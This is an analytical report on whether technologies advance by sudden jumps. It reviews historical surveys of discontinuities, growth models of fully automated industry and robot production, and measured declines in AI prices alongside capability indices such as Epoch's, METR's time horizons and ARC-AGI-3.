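| Type of measure | Trends | Trends with a jump of at least 10 years | Trends with a jump of at least 100 years |
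|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical features, such as the brightness of light | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Sudden advances are plausibly more common in single features than in overall performance because an engineer can usually improve one feature by sacrificing others. The Paris Gun fired higher than any earlier weapon, but its shells were small, its barrel wore out quickly and it was too inaccurate for targets much smaller than a city. The *Great Eastern* was an enormous ship, but it lost money. A manufacturer trying to lower the cost of a usable product has less room for such trade-offs, because the sacrifices show up as extra costs or a worse product.

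These numbers are weak evidence. If the type of measure made no difference, a split at least as lopsided as 13 out of 16 against 2 out of 6 would still occur by chance in about one in 19 samples. The trends are also not independent. Four measure the height of structures and four measure the size of ships, so the same few objects produced many of the jumps.

Cost matters most for manufacturing, and the survey has almost no data on it. According to Grace, only three of the trends measured overall value, taking costs into account, and none of them contained a discontinuity. Even if half of all such trends contained one, there would be a one-in-eight chance of finding none in a sample of three. Grace adds that these trends were especially hard to measure, so the researchers could easily have overlooked a jump. One of the three is the price of books, which is based on those 32 early prices.

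The survey therefore can't support the conclusion that costs never jump. Farmer and Lafond's 53 cost records are better evidence on that question, although most are short.

### Sempere's fifty technologies

Sempere wanted a sample that nobody had selected for sudden advances, so he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of articles on the history of technology. The list includes roller coasters, condoms, hearing aids and perpetual motion machines. He read about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous, without requiring numerical data.

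He concluded that 19 of the 50 technologies had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, including one in transistors that he was unsure about, which gives 24 per cent of the technologies, the top of his range.

The bottom of the range relies on AI Impacts' results. About a third of that group's trends had a clear jump of a century or more, so Sempere guessed that about a third of his 12 would pass its stricter test. That gives four, or 8 per cent of the sample. He also estimated that a technology has roughly a 0.1 per cent chance of such a jump each year, the same as AI Impacts' average. The two estimates are not independent, because his relies partly on AI Impacts' ratio. His earlier *Discontinuous Progress* also began as a response to AI Impacts' request for research on possible jumps.

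His ratings of familiar products show how much depends on what he counted:

| Technology | Discontinuity? | Size | Sempere's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Yes | Big | Speed of production at Ford, 1913 |
| Printing | Yes | Big | Gutenberg |
| Aluminium | Yes | Big | Cheaper refining, 1886 |
| Glass | Yes | Medium | Cheaper and faster production |
| Timekeeping | Maybe | Medium | Cheaper clocks in the Industrial Revolution, then quartz and atomic clocks |
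| Candles | Yes | Small | Moulding machine, 1834 |

The rating for cars fits the labour needed to assemble a Model T chassis, but not the car's price, which fell steadily. For timekeeping, Sempere noted that he did not know how expensive clocks were before the Industrial Revolution, and he does not mention the pendulum in his notes.

According to his notes, only three of the 12 big discontinuities were clearly jumps in the cost or speed of production: aluminium, Ford's cars and the transistor radios of the 1950s. Those three make up 6 per cent of the whole sample. Most of the other big discontinuities were new capabilities, such as powered flight, spaceflight and radar.

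Sempere acknowledged that his interest in discontinuities probably made him see too many. He had no fixed definition of "big". Even if all his ratings were right, finding big discontinuities in 12 of 50 randomly sampled technologies would be compatible with a true share of about 14 to 37 per cent. AI Impacts had already examined eight of the technologies on his list and found discontinuities in three, whereas Sempere thought that seven of the eight plausibly had a big one.

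A broad topic such as robotics also has more chances to contain a jump than a narrow one such as condoms. Sempere compared the two kinds of topic and found big discontinuities in 24 per cent of each, though the groups were small.

### Slow trends and high scores

Sempere's method at least avoids the high scores that AI Impacts' method gives to small improvements in slow trends.

The tallest structure standing in the world rose from 5 metres in 10,000 BC to 151 metres in 1549, an average of 1.3 centimetres a year. In 1569 Beauvais Cathedral in France reached 153 metres. At the average rate, those extra two metres should have taken 158 years. They took 20, so the cathedral counts as a discontinuity of 138 years. Some of the largest improvements in AI Impacts' data score far lower:

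| Event | Improvement on the previous record | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| Beauvais Cathedral, height, 1569 | 1% | 138 years |
| Washington Monument, height, 1884 | 6% | 106 years |
| Singer Building in New York, height, 1908 | 11% | 383 years |
| Pellets launched into space, altitude after one day, 1957 | 645-fold | 35 years |
| Experiment in slowing light, 1999 | 5,900-fold | 37 years |

The judgement about clear departures removes the most trivial cases. Of the 39 discontinuities of at least a century, 25 failed that test, including all three buildings in the table. But the test also removes real advances with poor records. Sempere objected that it had excluded the fall in book prices after Gutenberg, and it also excluded Whitney's cotton gin.

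The baseline matters just as much for manufactured goods. If a product's cost falls by 1.6 per cent a year, as the price of nails did, a sudden cut of 15 per cent puts it ten years ahead of trend, and an ordinary swing in the price of steel could cause a cut that large. Transistors became about 39 per cent cheaper every year, so their cost would have had to fall suddenly to about a 145th of its old level to get ten years ahead. A count of discontinuities will therefore include far more from slow industries than from fast ones, even though costs changed most in the fast ones.

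## Models of fully automated industry

In all the histories so far, people ran the machines, so a manufacturer who wanted to double output had to hire more workers or get more from existing ones. Several recent forecasts estimate how fast output could grow if AI and robots removed that limit and factories could produce everything a new factory needs, including its labour. Using ordinary statistics on equipment, output and prices, the forecasters calculate that physical output could double about once a year, compared with once every few decades today. Varying the inputs changes this figure less than one might expect. But the figure assumes that industry is already automated and reinvests almost everything it makes, and getting there from today's economy would take longer.

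### A tenfold gain from human workers

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, starts with a stage in which AI can do all the thinking but people still do the manual work. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI systems watch what they do, advise them in real time and plan the work of whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold:

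| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3 | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | Office workers whose jobs AI has taken over switch to manual work |

The factors multiply to 12, which they round down. Only the first two are productivity gains, so output per hour would rise about sixfold. Even the sixfold figure may include some gains twice, since top firms could be ahead partly because they employ the best workers.

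The factor of three for firms also looks high. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, cites official figures for American manufacturing plants. A plant more productive than 90 per cent of plants in its industry gets about 50 per cent more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder thinks AI could close only about a third of such gaps. But according to a comment on Davidson and Hadshar's note, David Manheim objected that the tenfold estimate could be far too low if the best workers are many times better than the average.

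A bigger difficulty is that some industries have little spare capacity. American mines already run at about 85 per cent of capacity and utilities at 73 per cent, so even with better instructions, their staff could not get ten times as much coal or electricity out of the same equipment.

### Robots that build robots

In the next stage, robots replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar measure the speed of this stage by how long the number of robots in the world takes to double, which was most recently six years. Using two methods, they estimate that if AI controlled today's physical technology, a doubling would take about a year.

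The first model compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022 American manufacturers added value equal to about 48 per cent of the value of their buildings and equipment. If all of that added value had been new buildings and equipment, manufacturers would have doubled their capital in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar assume that AI management could cut this time by a factor of two to four. They also ignore the cost of human labour, because they think running factories day and night would more than make up for it.

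The second route asks how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its own cost. They assume that it costs $100,000, works three times as many hours as a person on $40,000 a year, and is twice as productive per hour:

$100,000 ÷ ($40,000 × 3 × 2) = 0.42 years, or 5 months

That estimate is too short, because today's price covers only a small share of the factory that made the robot. For the number of robots to double every year, new factories have to pay for themselves in about a year instead of ten. Accounting for this raises the estimate to one or two years, and removing the cost of human thinking from the price brings it back to about one. Both methods therefore give a doubling time of about a year only after adjustments of a factor of two or more, and the note's appendix ends with a doubling time of "a few years".

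Robots should also get cheaper as factories make more of them, as Wright's law predicts. When the cost halves, the same spending buys twice as many robots, so the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar conclude from published cost curves that the cost would halve after the number of robots had doubled between one and five times. If halving the cost takes three doublings, each doubling takes 21 per cent less time than the last. If the first took 12 months, the next three would take 9.5, 7.6 and 6 months, and the number of robots would in theory become infinite in under five years. Some physical limit would have to prevent this, and they suggest a minimum doubling time of days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

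Davidson and Hadshar's range of one to five doublings is somewhat optimistic, since some of the industries in their table needed up to ten. At the 4 per cent learning rate that Lafond and colleagues found for wartime military products, halving the cost would take 17 doublings. Davidson and Hadshar add that robots also need mines, factories and power stations, any of which could become the bottleneck if it improves more slowly.

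### Binder's input-output model

Binder includes these other industries from the start. He uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and in 1945 used it to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. In the first part of his series, Binder uses the 2017 US tables, which divide the economy into 398 sectors, as follows.

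1. For each sector, he calculates how much of every good it uses up per dollar of output, such as the steel in a dollar's worth of cars.
2. He adds the buildings and equipment that each sector needs per dollar of yearly output, and works out which sectors make them. He includes roads, water systems and public power stations, which raise the total from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.
3. He allows for wear. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 per cent of its value a year and buildings 2 to 4 per cent.
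4. He requires the economy to make exactly enough of every good:

output = goods used up + replacements for worn-out capital + growth rate × capital in use

In matrix form this is x = Ax + Dx + gKx, where x lists the output of every sector, A, D and K contain the figures from the first three steps, and g is the growth rate. If households take none of the output, only one mix of sectors lets every sector grow at the same rate. That rate, called the von Neumann growth rate after the mathematician John von Neumann, is the fastest the economy can sustain.

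One example is a hypothetical economy with two sectors, machines and energy. Making $1 of machines a year takes a stock of machines worth $1, plus 20 cents of energy a year. Making $1 of energy a year takes a stock of machines worth $5. A tenth of all machines wear out every year, and labour is free.

To make $100 of machines a year, the machine factories need $100 of machines and $20 of energy. The power stations that supply this energy need another $100 of machines. The economy therefore owns $200 of machines and makes half that amount every year:

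growth rate = 100 ÷ 200 − 0.1 = 0.4 a year

New machines start producing immediately, so growth compounds continuously and the doubling time is 0.693 ÷ 0.4, or 1.7 years. The economy can grow this way without new inventions as long as it keeps making five times as much machinery as energy.

Binder calculates that the real economy would have a growth rate of 0.61 if labour were free and equipment ran the same hours as now. Output would be 84 per cent higher after one year and would double in 1.1 years. He repeated the calculation with coarser data for 18 rich countries. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures he considers unreliable, the doubling times ranged from one year in France and Finland to 1.8 years in Germany.

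Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four fifths of what it makes, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Extra factories would be of little use without people to staff them. In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would rise from 1 to 17 per cent of output and construction from 5 to 20 per cent, while robots would make up only 1.4 per cent.

### Why energy takes four years to double

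The real economy does not start with that mix. Suppose the two-sector economy initially produces $100 of machines and $100 of energy a year. Households use $80 of the energy and the machine factories use $20. A tenth of the existing $600 of machines wears out each year, so $60 of the new machines are replacements. The other $40 has been going into offices. Once AI replaces the office workers, that $40 can go into new factories and power stations, while households keep their $80 of energy.

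Most of this economy is still tied up in supplying households. That takes $80 of energy, plus $10 to make replacements for the machines involved. Only the last $10 of energy is available for growth, and only that part grows at the full rate of 0.4:

energy after t years = 90 + 10 × e^(0.4t)

| Energy output | Time taken |
|---|---|
| $100 to $200 | 6.0 years |
| $200 to $400 | 2.6 years |
| $400 to $800 | 2.1 years |

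Machine output doubles for the first time in only 2.7 years, because half of it was available from the beginning.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder solves the same problem for the American economy, divided into 71 sectors. He reports that electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. It grows slowly because it is already a large part of the economy, which leaves few resources elsewhere to redirect to it, and because each unit of output needs a lot of equipment. Robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

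The four years start when AI can replace every worker that industry needs. The model assumes that from then on, a planner puts every machine to its best use. Real investors would make mistakes, as the owners of early French cotton mills did. They might also keep old plants running for as long as American manufacturers kept their shafts and belts.

### Costs, delays and consumption

Binder also tested how far his result depends on free labour, cheap materials and instant construction. Each row of this table adds one more cost to those above it:

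| Added cost | Growth rate (doubling time), present working hours | Growth rate (doubling time), round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.85 (0.8 years) |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) |
| More expensive mining and energy | 0.51 (1.4 years) | 0.70 (1.0 years) |
| Construction delays | 0.45 (1.5 years) | 0.59 (1.2 years) |
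| Household consumption | 0.23 (3.0 years) | 0.32 (2.2 years) |

Replacing workers costs little in the model because Binder assumes a $30,000 robot that does the work of about four people. By his own figures, the growth rate at present working hours would fall by two fifths, from 0.56 to 0.33, if robots cost ten times as much and the AI needed ten times as much computing. Yet he writes in a later article that a tenfold increase would make no significant difference. Estimates of how much computing would match a human brain span a factor of 10,000, so ten times the central figure isn't an extreme case.

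Delays matter more the faster an economy grows. In the third part of the series, Binder explains this with a single sector in which capital produces a fraction a of its own value every year and new capital waits L years before it starts work:

growth rate = a × e^(−growth rate × L)

If a is 0.6, the growth rate is 0.6 with no delay, 0.47 with a half-year delay and 0.32 with a two-year delay. For the table, Binder assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. A six-month average wait means about a year of construction, because materials arrive throughout the work. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years.

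Permits are harder to fit into this calculation. Waiting for a permit ties up little capital if companies can apply well in advance, but a refusal stops the project. Binder answers that the factories would go to whichever state or country allowed them, and that the others would then face pressure to follow. That is plausible, but it could take a while, because a country with 1 per cent of the world's industry would need almost seven doublings to match the world's current output.

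Natural resources slow growth less than one might expect. The copper content of ore has fallen from about 2 per cent in 1900 to 0.5 per cent, and Binder estimates that an economy ten times the size would need 3.3 times as much mining capital per tonne. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring. Oil is a tighter limit, since building four times today's capital would use up most of what remains. Running the whole grid on solar power and four-hour batteries, at prices projected for 2030, would cut round-the-clock growth from 0.79 to 0.45. A reader pointed out that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed and said batteries could be expensive.

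Consumption reduces growth the most, roughly halving the rate in the table. In the later article, Binder says an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, a figure that seems to leave out the delays and mining costs. He expects countries to reinvest more than half, because rivals would otherwise overtake them. If the growth rate under full reinvestment were 0.8, a country that reinvested everything would produce twice as much after two years as one that started out equal and reinvested half.

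By contrast, Binder's assumption that industry keeps its existing techniques lowers his estimate of growth. Automated plants would not need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments, and in such a fast-growing economy it would pay to build cheap equipment that wears out quickly. He estimates that these and similar changes would bring the doubling time to four to eight months.

He also found that the American economy of 1947 could have reproduced itself more than twice as fast as today's if its labour had been free. Since then manufacturers have saved labour by installing more machinery for each unit of output. Mechanisation raised output per hour, but it also increased the capital that an automated economy would have to copy.

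### How many robots could factories make?

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière start from present-day robot factories. They assume that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, while human managers and workers still run the factories that make them. They leave out any help robots could give in building more robots.

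| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

These doubling times are for yearly output, whereas Davidson and Hadshar's is for the number of robots in existence. The figure for humanoids is also a poor guide to the future, because very few are made and most buyers want them for research or publicity.

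To estimate the effect of a surge in demand, Denain and Rivière looked at wartime production. American fighter plane output grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War surge and 2.8 a year during it. In the most comparable cases, surges multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Applying the same increase to humanoid robot production from the end of 2027 gives 10 to 30 million robots a year by the end of 2030.

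Denain and Rivière's count of factories and parts gives a lower figure. A humanoid needs about six planetary reducers, gearboxes that trade a motor's speed for turning force. The world makes only 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else bought any. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. They conclude that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Since they expect about 200,000 a year at the end of 2027, output would still have to double every six to eight months to reach the plausible range.

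Benjamin Todd's estimate is much higher. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, at roughly 1,500 kilograms each. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd assumes that car factories could produce half that weight in 80-kilogram robots, or about a billion robots a year. He thinks they might reach that rate in less than five years, because carmakers switched to tanks and aircraft within a few years during the Second World War. If the robot industry had to build its own factories and doubled its output every year, growing from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years.

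The wartime record does not support the faster figure, which requires output to grow tenfold every year to go from 10,000 humanoids to a billion in five years. American munitions output grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year, and synthetic rubber, the fastest case in Denain and Rivière's comparison, grew by a factor of 4.65. A billion humanoids would also need about 2,000 times as many planetary reducers as the world now makes. One reader told Todd that parts and materials delay production far more often than the factory does, and predicted that the change would take 20 years. Todd had already acknowledged that some component might become the bottleneck, though he also expects advanced AI to make expansion 2 to 10 times as fast as in the past.

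### Missing workers, parts and buyers

All these forecasts depend on robots that can do practically any physical job. The economists Jones and Tonetti show how much unautomated tasks can hold back growth. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened, even though machines kept improving.

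Binder replies that output could still grow a lot if people had to do a few remaining tasks. If they had to do one task in 20, workers released from the other 19 could take it on, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This is the bottleneck formula with 95 per cent of the work automated. That result depends on the released workers having the right skills and living in the right places. The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts this in a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. He points out that if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 per cent of its tasks, that person has to be in Chile.

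Lee also expects reliability to be a problem. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or more robots that are cheap and easy to repair. Binder's $30,000 robot earns about $5,000 a week, so one that broke down for good after a week would lose $25,000. Cotra thinks poor control limits today's humanoids more than poor bodies do. She argues that if the bodies are good enough, forecasters should extrapolate humanoid production as they do solar panel production.

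Some supplies could run short even if total spending on them is small. A reader of Binder's first article suggested that advanced computer chips might be the main limit, because chip-making is complex and slow to expand. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs and that manufacturers could compensate for long lead times by expanding the industry. But he said he hadn't studied chips in detail and might have missed the problem because his tables group chips into a larger sector. Lee raises the related difficulty that much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory exists only in the heads of its staff. Cotra replies that companies would profit from training AI on that knowledge, or that a capable enough AI could rediscover it by trial and error.

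Economists have a more general objection to models of this kind. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that growth can stay fast forever only if each addition to capital raises output as much as the last, so even slightly diminishing returns would eventually slow it. Binder's fixed recipes rule out diminishing returns, except where he adds them for mining. But even if all mining needed 20 times as much capital, his economy would still double about every four years. Slightly diminishing returns could therefore allow several fast doublings before growth slows.

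Another reader asked Binder who would want to buy a car every other day. Binder later pointed out in an article that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Output could therefore double at least three times before people had everything they wanted, and governments competing for military power could use even more. But many people could not pay for the goods, especially if robots had taken their jobs, so sales would depend on who owned the robots and how they shared the income.

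## Measured changes in AI costs and capabilities

The automated industry in those forecasts needs AI that is capable and cheap enough to replace people. Companies have sold access to large language models since 2021, so there are now enough prices and test results to apply the same measures to AI as to nails and cars. The price of reaching a given test score has fallen by 80 to 92 per cent a year, but the list price of any particular model barely changes. Programmers who use AI have increased the number of programs they release far less than the amount of code they write.

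### Tokens, scores and tasks

AI companies charge by the token, a small piece of text that is often a short word or a few letters. Token prices are easy to collect, but models differ in how many tokens they use to answer the same question. Researchers therefore also calculate the price per benchmark score, which is the cost of reaching a given score on a standard test, and the price per completed task.

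The price per token and the cost of completing a task can move in opposite directions. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, and Epoch AI estimates that the cost fell by about a factor of three. Since the number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6, each token must have become nearly three times as expensive. Someone tracking only token prices would miss that the cost of reaching this score was falling at a rate of about a factor of five a year.

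### The price of a token

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 list prices with results from 64 benchmarks. An index that follows each model's own price from January 2025 to July 2026 falls by only 7 per cent a year. Sichel used the same matched-model method for nails, but it works badly for AI because companies rarely cut an existing model's price and instead release a better one at a similar price.

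To include those improvements, Zhu gave each model a capability score based on its benchmark results and fitted this equation:

log(price per token) = constant + β × capability + month effect

Here β is the extra price of a more capable model, and changes in the month effect are changes in the price of a given capability. That price fell by 40 per cent a year. The average list price rose slightly, so the fall came entirely from improvements in the models on sale.

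The fall also came in steps. Half of it came in February and September 2025, mainly because new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and two small versions of GPT-5 entered the index in those months. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, though a moderate fall is within the margin of error.

The 40 per cent estimate is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 10 to 59 per cent. The capability score is part of the problem. Results on six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones suggest that some models had seen the questions during training. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it did change the gaps between their scores. Zhu's three versions of the calculation gave falls of 40 to 59 per cent a year with all ten benchmarks and 29 to 32 per cent without the six.

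Sorting models by market tier gives similar rates. *Tiered Super-Moore’s Law* (Du, 2026) finds that token prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, equivalent to annual falls of 47 and 36 per cent. It also reports a 600-fold fall in token prices between 2020 and 2026. At the rates for the two tiers, prices would have fallen only about 44-fold and 15-fold in six years, so much of the 600-fold figure presumably comes from comparing expensive early models with cheap recent ones.

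### The price of a test score

The fastest measured price declines come from studies that fix a benchmark score and track the cheapest way to reach it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch's work on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The price of a given score fell by 47 per cent a quarter, which compounds to 92 per cent a year, or a factor of 13.

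In one of Roodman and Bye's examples, an OpenAI model from January 2025 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in advanced science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. The price fell by a factor of about 80 a year. Price declines slowed over time, from 66 per cent a quarter when a model first reached a given score to 32 per cent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up.

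Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that prices fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They counted only models that offered the best performance for their price. Including other models cut the estimated rate almost in half. They found that the price of achieving a score in the highest range on the science exam fell 31-fold a year, while the price of a score in the lowest range fell 1.7-fold.

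An older series from Epoch AI, still widely quoted, shows the price of reaching a given benchmark score falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. For GPT-4's score on the science exam, the rate is 40-fold. The list prices in that series fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to 12 cents in December 2024, or 27-fold a year. The 40-fold rate is higher because it comes from a fitted line that starts above the first price and ends below the last. Gundlach and colleagues say their own rates are lower because they counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use, had many more models per benchmark, and left out 2023, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

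No study has fully reconciled Zhu's 40 per cent with Epoch's 92. Zhu's index averages over all models, while Epoch tracks the cheapest way to reach each score, including the choice of how long a model reasons. Even when Zhu tracked only the cheapest token among fairly capable models, the price fell by just 37 or 57 per cent a year, depending on the capability required. The rest of the gap must come from differences in token use, the scores and the periods the studies cover.

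Zhu also tried to estimate the price per completed task but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, so Zhu could not use them to check whether a model had become more or less wordy over time. The counts also leave out retries, checking and a person's final approval. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article predicted that these steps would make the price of finished work fall much more slowly than the price of achieving a test score.

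### What the price leaves out

Sellers' margins in AI are unlikely to be as steady as they probably were in eighteenth-century watchmaking. Another reader noted that investors are covering large losses at AI companies, so subsidies may explain some of the fall in prices. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* adds that companies may tune their models to popular benchmarks, which would make a given score a less reliable measure of capability.

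Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models to separate technical progress from competition. Anyone with suitable computers can run these models, so they should sell at close to cost. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they attribute a price fall of about threefold a year to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their estimate for the science exam as 3.22-fold, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.54 to 6.75, and the contribution of hardware as about 1.3-fold. Together these give a factor of about 4.2, so a total fall of five- to tenfold leaves a factor of 1.2 to 2.4 for thinner margins and other causes.

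The best available performance has become more expensive, even though the cost of matching the previous year's performance falls sharply each year. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the leading models on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 a task on one test of its o3 model. About half of the measured progress on the science exam was associated with this higher spending.

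### Beside watches, nails and cars

The watch and nail prices in this table are adjusted for inflation, but the AI and Model T prices are not. At these rates of change, the adjustment makes little difference, except for the list price of a single model.

| Product | Period | Yearly fall in price | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver watches, no quality adjustment | 1710–1809 | 1.3% | 53 years |
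| Nails | 1792–1930 | 1.6% | 43 years |
| Ford Model T | 1909–1916 | 12.9% | 5 years |
| AI, same model's token price (Zhu) | 2025–2026 | 7% | 10 years |
| AI, token price at a given capability (Zhu) | 2025–2026 | 40% | 16 months |
| AI, fixed test score, algorithms only (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2024–2025 | 67% | 8 months |
| AI, fixed test score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2024–2025 | 80–90% | 4–5 months |
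| AI, fixed test score (Roodman and Bye) | 2023–2026 | 92% | 3 months |

Even Zhu's central estimate is about three times the rate for the Model T. At Epoch's rate, the price of achieving a given test score falls further in a year than the price of nails did between 1792 and 1930.

Roodman and Bye also report that the price of AI fell four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing, six times as fast as computing, 18 times as fast as lithium batteries and 54 times as fast as electricity. These seem to be ratios of logarithmic rates. If so, prices fell each year by about 47 per cent for sequencing, 35 per cent for computing, 13 per cent for batteries and 5 per cent for electricity, which means batteries became cheaper at about the same pace as the Model T.

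That comparison covers very different periods. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the AI data begin only in 2023, with earlier values extrapolated, while the computing series covers about 60 years. New products often improve fastest at the start, as many American munitions did during the Second World War. Comparing AI's first few years with several decades of electricity therefore probably makes AI look more exceptional than it is.

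These prices also show no discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense. Epoch's coarser evidence suggests that the price of reaching a given score has fallen at about the same rate since companies began selling access to language models, so there is no slower earlier trend to compare it with. If prices were already falling 13-fold a year, getting ten years ahead of that trend would require a sudden drop by a factor of more than 100 billion.

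### A faster rise in the capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index tracks how quickly the best models improve, which prices at a fixed score don't measure. It combines many benchmarks into one number, so it can compare models that have no benchmarks in common. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026.

Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the top score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. A later Epoch analysis, with data up to September 2026, puts the rate at 14 points a year. GPT-6 Astra fits this pace, as the top score rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and Astra. Progress therefore seems to have sped up and stayed faster for more than two years, with no single large step. By September 2026, after 2.4 years at 1.9 times the old pace,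 AI was about two years ahead of the earlier trend, which is far too little for a substantial discontinuity.

However, the index has no natural unit, so its scores don't show what percentage better a model with 160 points is than one with 150, and a point may not represent the same improvement at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Zhu's capability scores rank models much as Epoch's index does, and removing a few benchmarks changed the gaps between models but not their order. Acceleration is measured from these gaps, so a finding of acceleration could also depend on which benchmarks are included. In November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Epoch switched the index to a new statistical model that better estimates its uncertainty. The scores above predate that change.

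### Time horizons that outgrew the test

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their capability in human working time. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
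| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that AI models' time horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 (3.6-fold growth a year) and every 89 days since 2024 (17-fold). Growth therefore sped up here too, though by how much is uncertain. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, or about sevenfold growth a year, for the stricter time horizon at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time. In March 2026, a correction cut METR's time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent, which is about a month of progress at the 89-day doubling rate.

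The larger problem is that METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A model that can do nearly all the tasks in a test might have a horizon of 20 hours or 200. An estimate of "at least 16 hours" therefore reflects the test's limits as much as the model's ability, and METR's series cannot show whether progress has sped up or slowed down since early 2026.

A longer horizon also doesn't measure how much cheaper the work becomes. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50 per cent horizon for roughly 3 per cent of what a person would cost, and that this share has not increased as the models improved. On this view, the cost per task has risen because the tasks are longer. But half of all attempts at that horizon fail, so the comparison is less favourable if a person has to check which ones succeeded.

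### Why ARC-AGI-3 looks like a jump

Scores have risen most abruptly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation. It tests whether a model can work out how to solve unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best score on the foundation's standard set-up rose from 0.5 per cent at the test's release in March 2026 to 62.7 per cent by early September.

Part of the abruptness comes from the scale, which cannot go below 0 or above 100 per cent. Scores on such scales often rise slowly near the bottom, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top, even if the underlying ability improves steadily. Statisticians often correct for this by using log-odds, the logarithm of the share right divided by the share wrong:

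| Date | Best score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 0.5% | −5.3 |
| 24 July 2026 | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| 3 September 2026 | 62.7% | +0.5 |

Progress seems to have sped up from about 7 percentage points a month to 24, but in log-odds it was roughly constant, at about 1.1 a month and then 1.0. Three scores are too few to establish a trend, but these can be explained without an acceleration.

They also can't show a discontinuity, because there are no scores from before March 2026 to establish a trend. Researchers tend to publish this kind of benchmark while the best models still fail it, so a first score near zero is partly by design.

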